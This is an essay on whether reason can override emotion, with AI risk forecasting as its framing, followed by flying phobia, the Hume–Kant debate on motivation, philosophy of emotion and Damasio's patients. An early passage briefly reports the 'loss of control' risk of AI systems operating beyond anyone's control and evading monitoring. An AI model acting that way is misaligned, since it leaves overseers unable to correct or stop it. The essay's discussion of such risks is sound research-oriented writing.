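# Can Reason Override Emotion and Biological Drives? A Premise in Thinking About AI Risk

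## The claim that reason can override emotion, and three ways to read it

The override claim is that reason can override emotional and biological drives. In everyday life this is almost too obvious to state, since people skip dessert, sit still for the dentist and talk themselves out of sending angry emails. It matters more in arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where people try to judge a danger that is unfamiliar, may be years or decades away, and has no past cases to count. Someone who gives a probability that AI will wipe out humanity is asking others to trust their reasoning, and to trust that dread, excitement or wishful thinking did not distort it.

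*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey produced with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that there is now solid data on some harms from AI, while researchers studying risks that may arise from future systems rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. One such risk is "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Some experts find human extinction by this route plausible. Others think that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

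In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction by AI the way an insurer prices a driver's risk, because it has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to work out a rate. They add that there is no theory to calculate from either, whereas for asteroids scientists can estimate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing partly that explicit probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress well.

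There is a more formal version of the worry in *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, the website at the centre of a movement that studies how to reason better. It starts from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives before seeing some evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares how strongly two rival hypotheses predicted that evidence. If a theory on which AI ends in catastrophe and a theory on which it ends well predict present-day events equally well, the ratio is 1, and another uneventful year leaves a person's odds unchanged, whether they began at 1 to 9 or 1 to 999.

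A reader of the essay objected that aliens could work out what a moon-sized meteor would do to their planet even if none had ever struck it, and that everyday life provides plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. The author replied that the aliens agree about the physics, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about which mechanisms are at work. A ratio of exactly 1 is a strong assumption, since rival theories of AI can differ over what near-term systems will do. But to the extent that it holds, later evidence cannot remove the influence of whatever shaped the starting odds, including feelings.

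### Emotion, drive, desire and two kinds of rationality

Researchers have no agreed definition of emotion. Theorists mostly agree on the typical characteristics of emotions but disagree on their nature, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) illustrates those characteristics with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous, feels awful, has a racing heart and a dropped jaw, attends to nothing else and tends to flee. Some theorists treat the feeling as essential, others the appraisal, and others the readiness to act. Drawing on these views, an emotion can be defined as a response, such as fear or love, that involves appraising something as good or bad and prepares the body and mind to act.

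The disagreement matters for the override claim because, if fear were simply the judgement that something is dangerous, learning that it is safe should end the fear. Often it does not. Philosophers call this an emotion's "recalcitrance to reason", and a stock example is someone who judges that flying is not dangerous but remains afraid of it. Some compare this to a visual illusion in which a pencil looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The philosopher Bennett Helm objects that nobody is irrational for seeing a bent pencil, whereas a fear that one judges baseless still pushes one to act.

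A drive is a motivational state, such as hunger or sexual desire, that serves a bodily need or an evolved function. An office worker who skipped breakfast and cannot concentrate at noon is feeling a drive, and she can feel it without having appraised anything.

Desire, in the broad sense used here, means wanting something to be the case, with or without emotion. Plenty of people want to file their tax return on time, for example, though this desire serves no bodily need and comes with little emotion. The breadth of the term matters because the claim that reason can move people without emotion is much weaker than the claim that it can move them without desire.

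"Rational" also has two senses. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, as when someone sees a black sky and concludes that it will probably rain. Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's ends, as when the same person takes an umbrella to stay dry. A person can have one without the other, for example by correctly predicting rain but leaving the umbrella at home despite wanting to stay dry.

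### A passenger who knows the statistics

A passenger may be afraid of flying despite knowing how safe it is. *Is it possible to overcome a fear of flying?* (Tulett, 2026) quotes US government data for 2010 to 2019 on deaths per billion passenger miles: 0.002 on commercial airlines, 0.31 on trains, 3.5 in cars and 212 on motorcycles. Per mile, travelling by car was about 1,750 times as deadly as flying on a commercial airline.

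*Fear of Flying* (Loxton, 2011) describes its author's own dread of flying. Loxton writes for the magazine *Skeptic* and knows that flying is safe, but dreads it anyway: "My problem is not innumeracy, but visceral terror." His fear doesn't follow the small risk that exists. He is tense at cruising altitude, the safest part of the flight, and starts to relax as the plane descends and the risk rises. In 2006 he drove his family from Vancouver to a conference in Los Angeles, over several days, to avoid a couple of hours in the air. Although his beliefs about the danger were accurate throughout, he chose a poor way to stay alive. It was a perfectly good way to avoid terror, so whether he was instrumentally rational depends on which end he was serving.

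On the first reading of the override claim, the motive reading, reasoning alone can move a person to act, with no desire or emotion behind it. The statistics by themselves do not seem to get the passenger onto the plane. They give her grounds to expect a safe landing in Lisbon, but if she has no wish to be there, she will stay at home, and nobody would call her unreasonable. A defender of the motive reading can answer that accident statistics are the wrong kind of reasoning. Suppose instead that she has promised to give evidence at a trial in Lisbon and concludes that she ought to go. That conclusion may move her by itself, as followers of Kant hold, or only because she already wants to keep her promises, as followers of Hume hold. Watching her board will not settle the disagreement, since both sides can explain why she does.

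Under the control reading, a reasoned aim can hold back a particular emotion or drive, though the aim may itself rest on a desire. The test is whether the passenger can board while afraid because she has thought it over and decided to go. Loxton does board. He has flown to Australia, although he stays tense on a flight until the plane begins its descent. He also takes a prescription drug, which he calls by far his most effective measure, and his use of it shows that "hold back" is ambiguous. A person can resist a fear directly, by walking down the jet bridge with shaking hands, or indirectly, by arranging, while calm, for a pill or therapy that will shrink the fear before she has to face it. The indirect method has good results. *Aviophobia and its relationship to stress and epileptic-like symptoms* (Laker, Bob and Riethof, 2026) describes a trial of two treatments after which more than 90%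 of the participants could take a commercial flight. Those people had spent ten weeks learning about aviation safety, relaxation and their own distorted thoughts, followed by further therapy, so the result is little evidence of what an unaided decision can do against a fear at full strength.

The third reading, the belief reading, is that a person can keep feelings from distorting a judgement of fact or probability. For the passenger, the question is whether fear changes her estimate of how likely her plane is to crash.

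In *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock (2016) asked a similar question of 60 people with strong flight anxiety and 55 with little or none. The participants imagined themselves in eight unpleasant flight scenarios and rated, from 0 to 100%, how likely each event was to really happen. In one, the plane collides with another five minutes after take-off. The ratings averaged 42.5% in the fearful group and 13.1% in the calm group. If the collision is typical of the eight scenarios, even 13% is far too high, and the ratings probably reflect something besides a considered view of how often planes crash.

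High estimates may cause fear, or a gloomy outlook may cause both, so the gap does not show that fear raised the estimates. The fearful group also gave higher ratings to misfortunes unrelated to aircraft, such as lightning setting fire to their house (an average of 20.6% across such events, against 10.8% for the calm group). The groups differed in other ways too, with women making up 52 of the 60 fearful flyers and 25 of the 55 calm ones.

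In a 1997 study cited by Mavromoustakos and colleagues, however, Wilhelm and Roth asked fearful and calm flyers impersonal questions, such as how many people die in commercial airline accidents, and the two groups gave equivalent answers. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people and different questions, but it suggests that a person might judge the risk of flying correctly in general and still misjudge it for her own flight. Laker and colleagues report a similar split in people with the phobia, who often know that their fear is not rational but still tend to greatly overestimate the risk.

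### Why evidence for one reading does not carry over

None of the three readings follows from another. They describe separate abilities rather than degrees of one, so a person could have one and lack another, as the example of the passenger shows.

If every action needs a desire, the motive reading is false, but the control and belief readings can still be true. The passenger can board despite her fear because she badly wants to see her daughter, and she can still give the correct odds of a crash. If the motive reading is true, her judgement that she ought to go gives her some push towards the gate by itself. But that push may always be too weak to overcome her terror, and the judgement may rest on a badly distorted view of the danger, since a judgement can move her without being accurate.

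People's beliefs about a danger also don't settle whether they can control their response to it. One passenger may know the accident rate precisely and still be unable to board, while another believes she has a one in ten chance of dying but boards because her daughter is ill. Something like the second case may be common. Of the 60 fearful flyers in the study by Mavromoustakos and colleagues, whose ratings of disaster were so high, 45 (75%) had taken at least one flight in the previous twelve months, compared with 85% of the calm group. The survey didn't cover how they managed it, and some may have had help from alcohol or medication.

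Evidence for one reading therefore does not support another, unless there is a separate reason to think that the two abilities go together in real people. For example, an AI researcher who works through weekends on a problem that frightens her has shown impressive self-control, but her estimate of the danger may still be influenced by fear. An accurate estimate also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

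The passenger can also look up the true accident rate, and researchers can compare a frightened person's estimate with it to see whether the estimate is too high or too low. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so a distorted estimate looks the same as a sound one, and it is not obvious in advance whether feelings push people towards alarm or towards comfort.

### Incoherent, false of humans, or true but limited

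A critic who says that reason cannot override emotion may mean one of several things. The strongest is that the override claim is incoherent, meaning that it could not be true of any being, just as nobody could be a married bachelor. If acting on purpose is just pursuing something one desires, then the motive reading is incoherent, and it could not be true even of a species more intelligent than humans.

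A claim can also be coherent but false of humans. The idea of a person who never sleeps contains no contradiction, but no such person exists.

A claim can also be true only for some people, up to a point, or under certain conditions. For example, swimmers can hold their breath for minutes but not hours.

Each verdict needs a different kind of support. We can show that a claim is incoherent only by argument, not with brain scans. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that no human being can do something: if Loxton is terrified and boards, then boarding while terrified is possible. To find out how far the ability extends, we have to measure how many people have it, how long they can sustain it, how much effort it takes and how much help they need. A limited verdict could still be useful for judgements about AI, because an estimate influenced by feeling can be useful if the feeling shifts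 it too little to change anyone's decision.

The dispute between Hume and Kant tests the motive reading, as do cases of patients who lost emotional responses after brain damage. Hunger and contraception test the control reading. Judgements about very large numbers of deaths, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's change of mind about AI risk, and forecasting tournaments on human extinction test the belief reading. LessWrong writers' comments on Mr Spock, the coldly logical officer in *Star Trek*, are evidence about which of the three readings people who worry about AI hold.

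## Hume and Kant on whether reason can move a person by itself

The disagreement over what moves the frightened passenger who has promised to testify in Lisbon goes back to two eighteenth-century books. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that reasoning never moves anyone without a passion, his word for both emotions and desires. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), argued that reason can move people by itself, and that they discover this when they see that they have a duty. Kant never addressed Hume's arguments directly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, so later philosophers have had to construct the debate themselves.

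### The whole world and a scratched finger

Hume claims that it is "not contrary to reason" for a man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. This applies even if the man could save the world by accepting the scratch, and knows how many people will die and that the scratch would heal in a few days.

Hume's argument divides reasoning into comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, and working out from experience what causes what. Arithmetic alone doesn't move anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes, and if he cared about nothing that depended on the total, he wouldn't add it up. Causal reasoning can give someone a new desire, but only if they already want or fear something. A woman who dreads toothache learns that dentists prevent it and comes to want an appointment. Her dread motivates her, and her reasoning directs that motivation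 toward seeing a dentist. Without the dread, learning that dentists prevent toothache would not make her want an appointment.

Hume then argues that only an impulse in the opposite direction could hold a passion back. If reason could supply that impulse, it could also move a person without any passion, which he has just argued it cannot do. He concludes that only a passion can oppose a passion, and that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

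He adds a separate argument about what passions are. A belief is a kind of copy of the world, and it is false when it copies the world wrongly. Hume thinks a passion copies nothing. His anger no more refers to other things than his thirst or his height does, so the facts cannot contradict it. He allows a passion to be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person picks means that will not work. The man protecting his finger has made neither mistake, and even in those two cases the fault is strictly in the judgement rather than the passion.

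Hume's argument doesn't depend on selfishness. He says it would be no more contrary to reason to accept total ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. He isn't endorsing either preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume's moral theory holds that we judge a character by how we feel about it from a "general point of view", setting aside our own interests and sympathizing with the people affected. Hume can therefore call the man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched monstrous, but not mistaken.

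Hume's claim that reason alone can't oppose a passion follows well enough if reasoning can't move anyone by itself. But that premise depends on the claim that reasoning only compares ideas and traces causes, which Hume doesn't prove in the section. Someone could object that reasoning can also discover what a person ought to do, and that this discovery can move the person.

The claim that passions copy nothing is harder to defend. Anger is normally directed at someone and about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion reports broad agreement that emotions represent things, with a small minority of researchers dissenting. Even if Hume were right that anger represents nothing, it would follow only that reasoning cannot contradict anger, not that reasoning cannot produce it. An afternoon of long division can cause a headache, even though a headache is neither true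 nor false.

### Passions that feel like reasoning

An obvious objection to Hume is that people often act against a strong feeling without noticing any other feeling that moves them. The passenger walking to her gate, for example, may be terrified and feel no love for the Portuguese courts.

Hume replies that some passions are calm. They "produce little emotion in the mind", and people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good. Reasoning is also calm, so people mistake these passions for it. A father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby may feel only tired, and might say he was just being sensible. But he wants the baby to be all right, and he would resist anyone who tried to keep him out of the room. Hume thinks that strength of mind is the victory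 of calm passions over violent ones.

This describes much of life well, but it is also suspiciously convenient. If a passion can exist without being felt, a Humean can attribute any act done without noticeable desire to a calm passion, and no example could count against the theory. A Humean can respond by asking for evidence beyond the single act. The father's wish for the baby's welfare also explains why he bought a thermometer and why he rings home from work. We would have less reason to believe in a calm passion that explained one action and left no other trace.

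### The man ordered to lie

Kant describes a man who says that his lust is irresistible whenever the opportunity arises. If a gallows stood in front of the house and the man knew he would be hanged on it as soon as he had satisfied himself, he would find that he could resist. Kant then supposes that the man's sovereign orders him, under the same threat, to give false evidence against an honourable man whom the sovereign wants to destroy. The man may not like to say whether he would overcome his love of life and refuse, but Kant says he has to admit that he could. He judges that he could "because he is conscious that he ought".

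Hume could explain the half about lust as the fear of death overcoming a weaker desire. Kant uses the half about the lie to rule out that explanation. The man wants to live more than he wants anything else, and by every ordinary calculation of self-interest he should lie. If he can refuse anyway, Kant thinks, something other than his wants must be able to move him.

Kant bases the example on an argument about moral law. A principle that tells people how to get what they want depends on their desires, which vary from person to person and can be known only through experience. Even if everyone wanted the same things, Kant says, that would be an accident, and a law binding on every rational being can't rest on an accident. Without the objects of desire, all that remains of a principle is its form, meaning whether everyone could adopt it as a law. He tests this on a man holding a deposit whose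 owner has died and left no record of it. The man's principle is to increase his fortune by every safe means. As a universal law, a rule that anyone may deny a deposit nobody can prove would destroy itself, because nobody would leave deposits. The man can work this out whatever he feels about money.

That is a test for principles, and it doesn't yet show that passing or failing it can move anybody. Kant admits that he offers no proof that it can. He calls our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason" that we cannot derive from anything more basic, and says it "forces itself on us". The example of the false witness is supposed to help readers find that fact in themselves.

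A sceptic can fairly say that people are poor judges of what they could do under threat of execution. The man might sincerely believe that he could refuse and then discover that he can't. If he does refuse, a Humean can explain it by passions such as pity for the accused, hatred of the tyrant, or dread of living on as a perjurer. Kant's defender can remove these passions one at a time by making the accused a stranger and the witness a man without pity or shame. But each removal makes it less obvious that he could still refuse, and a reader who remains certain may be imagining, without realizing it, someone who cares about honesty. Kant himself doubted that anyone has ever acted from duty alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

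### Respect, a feeling that comes from reasoning

Kant gives a long account of one moral feeling, which he calls respect, though readers often take him to mean that a moral person acts without any feeling. People tend to treat their own wants as if they determined what anyone should do. Recognising the moral law humbles this self-conceit, which hurts, but it also makes people look up to the law, which is closer to uplifting. Kant writes that when he meets a humble, plain man who is more upright than he is, "my mind bows whether I choose it or not". He insists that respect is "produced simply by reason" and requires no earlier feeling in favour of morality.

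Scholars disagree about where respect comes in the sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two interpretations, both well supported by Kant's texts. On the "intellectualist" interpretation, grasping the law moves a person to act, and she feels respect as a result. On the "affectivist" interpretation, grasping the law produces respect, which moves her to act.

If the affectivists are right, Hume and Kant are closer than their reputations suggest, because both think that a human being never acts without some feeling. They differ over whether reasoning can produce that feeling without an earlier passion. Hume would look for such a passion behind respect for the moral law, perhaps a wish to deserve one's own good opinion, while Kant says there is none. But Kant also admits that the influence of "a mere intellectual idea" on feeling is incomprehensible to theoretical reason,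 so his opponents can still ask why they should believe in it.

### Smith on beliefs, desires and the missing milk

Modern Humeans don't need Hume's strange view of anger. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, relied instead on a difference between believing and desiring that philosophers call direction of fit. A belief tends to disappear when a person perceives that it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire tends to persist and lead the person to change the world to match it. For example, a man may believe that there is milk in the fridge and also want there to be. When he opens the door and sees none, he loses the belief but keeps the desire, so he goes to the shop.

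The argument that Smith builds on this is short:

1. To have a reason that motivates you is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

It follows that everyone who acts for a reason has a desire. Consider the man who refuses to give false testimony. His goal is that no innocent man be hanged because of what he says, and having that goal means he wants something, however little he feels.

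One reply is that a single state, such as judging that something is wrong, might be both a belief and a desire. Smith thought such a state incoherent, since it would have to both disappear and persist given the same evidence. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that this overlooks that the belief and the desire are about different things. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for the world to change until racism stops being wrong. Her state could therefore match the facts about wrongness and also move her to reduce racism, without contradiction. Smith is left with the argument that a hybrid state is an unnecessary complication, because we can explain what people do with ordinary beliefs and desires.

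Law criticizes the definition itself in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*. Desires can also fade when the world does not match them, as in the economist Amartya Sen's examples of people who adapt to long deprivation by ceasing to want what they cannot have. Smith's definition covers only what desires tend to do, so it can allow some exceptions. Still, the distinction between beliefs and desires is less sharp than the milk example suggests.

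A bigger difficulty for the Humean is that Smith's argument, even if it succeeds, supports only half of the Humean theory of motivation. The theory holds that every intentional action needs a desire as well as a belief, and that reasoning alone supplies no basic desires. Smith's three steps address only the first claim. A Kantian can accept all three and add that the witness acquired his desire by recognising his duty. Pettit replied the same year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had missed the central issue between the two camps.

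### Owen Wingrave's family

Smith separates motivating reasons from normative ones, which are norms for what a person should believe, want or do. "She left because she was bored" gives a motivating reason, and "you have a reason to see a doctor" gives a normative one. Williams (1981) extended the Humean approach to normative reasons in *Internal and external reasons*. He argued that having a reason to do something means that it connects with something in the person's "subjective motivational set".

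Williams defines the set broadly, to include desires but also loyalties, projects, habits of emotional reaction and dispositions to value things, many of them unselfish. False beliefs don't give a person reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. Deliberation can also change the set, since a person who pictures an outcome vividly can lose or gain a desire for it. Williams says that rational processes can give rise to new motivations, and that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and ...".

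Williams denies that a person can have a reason that connects with nothing in their set of motivations. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen comes from a line of soldiers, and his family insists that he has a reason to join the army. He hates everything about military life, and no amount of clear thinking from his own motives would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that if the family were right, the reason would have to be able to explain Owen's enlisting if he ever did. The reason's existence alone couldn't explain it, since by hypothesis the reason existed all along while he stayed at home. Owen would have to come to believe that he had the reason, and that belief would have to bring a new motive with it. For the family to be right, he would have to reach that motive by deliberating correctly, rather than by being moved by speeches. But correct deliberation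 has to start from something he already cares about, and in this case nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist.

On Williams's view, if the man ordered to lie has any concern for honesty or for the accused, careful thought may show him a reason to refuse that he hadn't seen before. If he has no such concern, he has no such reason. His neighbours can still justly call him cruel or selfish, but Williams says that calling him irrational is "bluff".

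### Korsgaard's reply

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who works in Kant's tradition, replied in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* sets out her essay in detail before criticising it. Korsgaard separates content scepticism, the doubt that reason can tell anyone what to do beyond finding means to ends they already have, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that reason could move anyone even if it did. She claims that motivational scepticism has no independent force because it always rests on content scepticism.

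Humeans often say that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. Korsgaard agrees, but only if the person is rational. Reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons", and people are not always rational. Suppose a man wants to keep his tooth and knows that the free clinic next door could save it, but doesn't go. He has no false belief and has chosen no useless means, so his passions are not unreasonable in either of the two ways Hume mentions. A Humean therefore has to say that he doesn't want the tooth much, or that he wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks there is another possibility, which she calls true irrationality, in which the man sees that he has a reason to go but it fails to move him, perhaps because of rage, grief or illness.

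If a person can fail to be moved by a good reason to see the dentist, they can also fail to be moved by duty. Their indifference would not disprove the moral requirement, just as a student's failure to believe the conclusion of a sound proof would not disprove the theorem. She replies to Williams that every rational being's motivational set may include the capacity to respond to such requirements. His argument works against Kant only if the set contains nothing except ends and desires, which he had to show.

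Humeans have since offered an account of how the man with the tooth can be irrational. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* (Sinhababu, 2011) distinguishes a desire's standing strength from the force it exerts at a given moment. A vivid sight or thought can make a desire exert more force than its standing strength warrants. The sight of the drill does this to the man's desire to avoid pain, so he stays away from the dentist, which is irrational by the standard of his own desires.

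Russell's deeper objection is that Korsgaard explains why reasons sometimes fail to move people but not how they succeed, except to say that the person was rational. He compares this to explaining that a piece of wood won't light because it is damp, which leaves open how flames set dry wood alight. He also doubts the comparison with proofs, because believing a theorem doesn't move any muscles. Humeans can at least point to desires as the source of motivation, whereas Kantians have named no source except rationality itself.

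This objection is fair, though it supports Hume less than Russell supposes. Korsgaard observes that one can imagine a creature with desires that works out the means to its ends but is not moved to take them. So even a Humean must posit some capacity that carries motivation from an end to the means, and calling it "desire" does not explain how it works. Everyone agrees that people have this capacity, though, while the capacity to act on pure duty is disputed.

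Korsgaard's conclusion is also conditional. If reason has requirements that hold whatever a person wants, then rational people can act on them. This argument does not show that any such requirements exist, so the dispute returns to Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. Showing that he is violating a requirement of reason, and not just being horrible, would answer Hume's doubt about what reason can require and most of his doubt about whether it can motivate. Nobody has shown this to general satisfaction.

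### Emotions that fit, and fears that stay

Many philosophers of emotion now think emotions can be reasonable or unreasonable in their own right, so they reject both sides' treatment of emotion as something that reason serves, commands or produces. Fear presents a thing as dangerous, and it is fitting when the thing is dangerous. Anger at Tom for spreading gossip usually goes away when one learns that he didn't spread it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion adds that emotions can fail to cohere with each other, as when someone fears a disease because she cares about staying alive but feels no relief when it clears up.

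Martha Nussbaum revives the ancient Stoic idea that emotions are judgements about what matters to a person's life. On this view, reasons can support or undermine emotions as they can other judgements, and Nussbaum uses it both to defend emotions and to criticise them. She argues that anger at someone who pushes into a queue can be rational if the angry person is intent on stopping the behaviour, but that the desire for payback is irrational or otherwise objectionable.

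Patricia Greenspan ties emotions to evaluations more loosely. Someone waiting for a medical test result may reasonably feel worried or hopeful, depending on which part of the evidence they focus on, but at most one estimate of the chance of bad news is well supported. Her point is useful for the belief reading because it allows two people to share an accurate probability and both reasonably feel quite differently about it.

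Ronald de Sousa argues that emotions help us reason. Anyone making a decision faces endless facts, nearly all of them irrelevant, and checking each one would take forever. Emotions help by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. The hiker who meets the grizzly does not have to decide to ignore the colour of the moss. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has offered evidence for a related idea from patients with brain damage. But the same narrowing can mislead. A man in love doesn't notice his beloved's faults, and may miss strong evidence that she is deceiving him. If de Sousa is right, getting rid of all feeling would make it harder to pick out the relevant facts, but anyone who relies on feeling needs some way to check what it has left out.

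Fear that outlasts the judgement that there is no danger is a hard case for all these views. Hume thought that once we see our mistake, passions "yield to our reason without any opposition". His example is a man who stops longing for a fruit when someone convinces him that it tastes bad. That may be true of longing for fruit, but some people who know the accident statistics are still afraid when they fly.

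Hume's account also has the strange result that these passengers' fear is not unreasonable, while the fear of a passenger who has the statistics wrong is. He allows a passion to be unreasonable only when it comes with a false judgement, and these passengers judge the risk correctly. Most people would say the reverse, or at least find fault with both. Majeed quotes the philosopher Michael Brady's appeal to "an intuitive sense that there is something wrong" when fear persists in someone who judges that she is in little or no danger.

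Greenspan's looser account of fear explains the passenger better than Nussbaum's. If fear is a judgement, as Nussbaum holds, then the passenger judges both that she is in danger and that she isn't. But she sincerely denies that she is in danger and would happily bet against it. On Greenspan's account, she keeps the thought of a crash in mind with an intensity that her evidence doesn't warrant, which she can do without believing that a crash is likely. This also suggests why repeating the statistics does so little good, since she already accepts them. She needs a way to move her attention, and Greenspan thinks that people have some indirect control over that. Greenspan's own example is of building up an emotion rather than calming one. A customer with a complaint works up anger before confronting the shop by dwelling on how badly it treated her and avoiding sympathetic thoughts.

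### What moved the witness, and what held back his fear

Suppose that Kant's witness refuses to lie and goes to the gallows. According to the motive reading, reasoning alone could have moved him, with no desire or emotion behind it. If this means that no feeling or desire came between the thought and the act, then Hume rejects the motive reading as false of people, and Smith's argument implies that it is incoherent. Of the positions here, only the intellectualist version of Kant clearly keeps it. If it rules out only feelings and desires that were there before the reasoning began, then affectivist Kantians can accept it too, and so can Korsgaard, provided that reason really does make demands of its own. Williams allows reasoning to create new motives, but only from existing ones. The views of De Sousa, Greenspan and Nussbaum leave open whether reasoning alone can produce an emotion, since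 an emotion can be open to rational criticism either way.

The weaker version could still be true, but the Kantian has more to prove. Everyone accepts that people have desires and that reasoning can influence them, but only the Kantian also claims that there is a motive that needs no earlier desire.

None of this undermines the control reading, which doesn't depend on where the reasoned aim came from. All of these accounts explain how someone can hold back a strong passion in pursuit of such an aim. Hume denies that reason can oppose a passion, but he says in the same section that people often "counter-act a violent passion" in pursuit of their interests and designs. He thinks a calm passion restrains the violent one, guided by reasoning. Kant would credit the witness's restraint to respect for the moral law, and Williams would credit it to a loyalty that the witness had weighed against his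 life. Greenspan could add that the witness managed it partly by not thinking about being hanged.

They also agree that it has limits, but they cannot say where those limits are. Hume thinks no one has strength of mind on every occasion, and Korsgaard lists grief and rage among the things that can stop a reason from moving a person. Kant holds that no human being ever stops having to struggle with desire. The witness in his example is sure he could refuse, but "would perhaps not venture to affirm" that he would.

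## Patients who lost emotional responses after brain damage

Neurologists have studied people who kept their intelligence but lost much of their emotional response after brain damage. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio reported that these patients usually make much worse decisions than other people, the opposite of what we would expect if emotion mostly got in the way of good thinking. He argued that good decisions depend on emotion. The patients' bad decisions are well documented, but his explanation is more doubtful.

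### Elliot

Damasio's best-known patient, whom he calls Elliot, had a tumour the size of a small orange pressing on his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. The damage was worse on the right side and greatest in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. The regions that control movement and language were intact.

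Afterwards Elliot could do individual tasks at work but could not manage his job as a whole. While sorting a client's documents, he might stop and spend the rest of the day reading one of them carefully and intelligently, or spend a whole afternoon considering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him, as did later ones. Despite his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried briefly and divorced again. The authorities refused him disability payments until Damasio explained that a neurological condition had caused these problems.

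Their refusal is understandable, because Elliot did well on almost every test he took. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, attention and language were normal or better. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but Elliot had no trouble. He also gave sensible answers to questions that call for a rough estimate, such as "how many giraffes are there in New York City?".

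Elliot also still knew how to behave. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver asked him how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot might keep the spouse from getting angry, and what might happen after a bank teller handed a customer too much money. Elliot came up with as many good options as healthy people and thought about consequences more than they did. He scored at least as high on moral reasoning as most American men. But at the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

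Damasio took a while to notice that Elliot also showed little emotion, since he was pleasant and quietly funny. Elliot described the ruin of his life as though it had happened to someone else, and in many hours of conversation he never seemed sad, impatient or frustrated. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, he said that things that had once stirred strong feelings in him no longer did.

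Damasio and the psychologist Daniel Tranel then measured this in a group of patients with frontal damage, using skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly during an emotional reaction. A sudden noise raised it in these patients as much as in anyone else. Disturbing pictures raised it in healthy people and in patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, but not at all in the frontal patients, who could still describe the pictures and call them horrible or sad. By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with damage like Elliot's, and all of them made poor decisions and had flattened emotions.

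Twelve out of twelve is a striking correlation, but one injury can damage two abilities even if neither depends on the other. Patients also tend to see a specialist because their lives have gone wrong, so Damasio may never have met the people with similar injuries who were managing well.

On tests, Elliot's estimates and his predictions of how social situations would turn out were as good as other people's. He went wrong when he had to choose something and stick to it. His test results also count against the claim, which people sometimes draw from his case, that nobody can think straight without emotion. They mildly support the belief reading, since they suggest that accurate judgements of fact don't require normal emotion. But they don't show whether a healthy person who is frightened can stop the fear from affecting her estimates.

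### How a gut feeling could help someone decide

Damasio asks the reader to imagine owning a business and deciding whether to meet a potential client who is the archenemy of the reader's best friend. To decide by calculation alone, the owner would have to estimate the profit over several years, the damage to the friendship and how fast that damage would fade, and then convert these estimates into a common unit. Damasio thinks nobody can keep track of so much at once, and that a person who tried would take far too long or give up.

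His alternative is the somatic marker hypothesis, from *soma*, the Greek word for body. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person chooses something, it turns out badly, and she feels bad, with changes in her heart, gut and muscles. Her brain learns to connect that kind of choice with that bodily state.
2. When she later considers a similar choice, her brain brings back a version of the state. This is the somatic marker. Sometimes the body really changes, and sometimes the brain only simulates the change, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.
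3. The marker draws her attention to the possible bad outcome and turns her against the option, occasionally without her being aware of it. Markers for good outcomes attract her in the same way.
4. She reasons about the few options that are left.

Damasio claims that the markers make decisions faster and more accurate by leaving less to reason about. They therefore don't replace reasoning, and he allows that they can mislead it.

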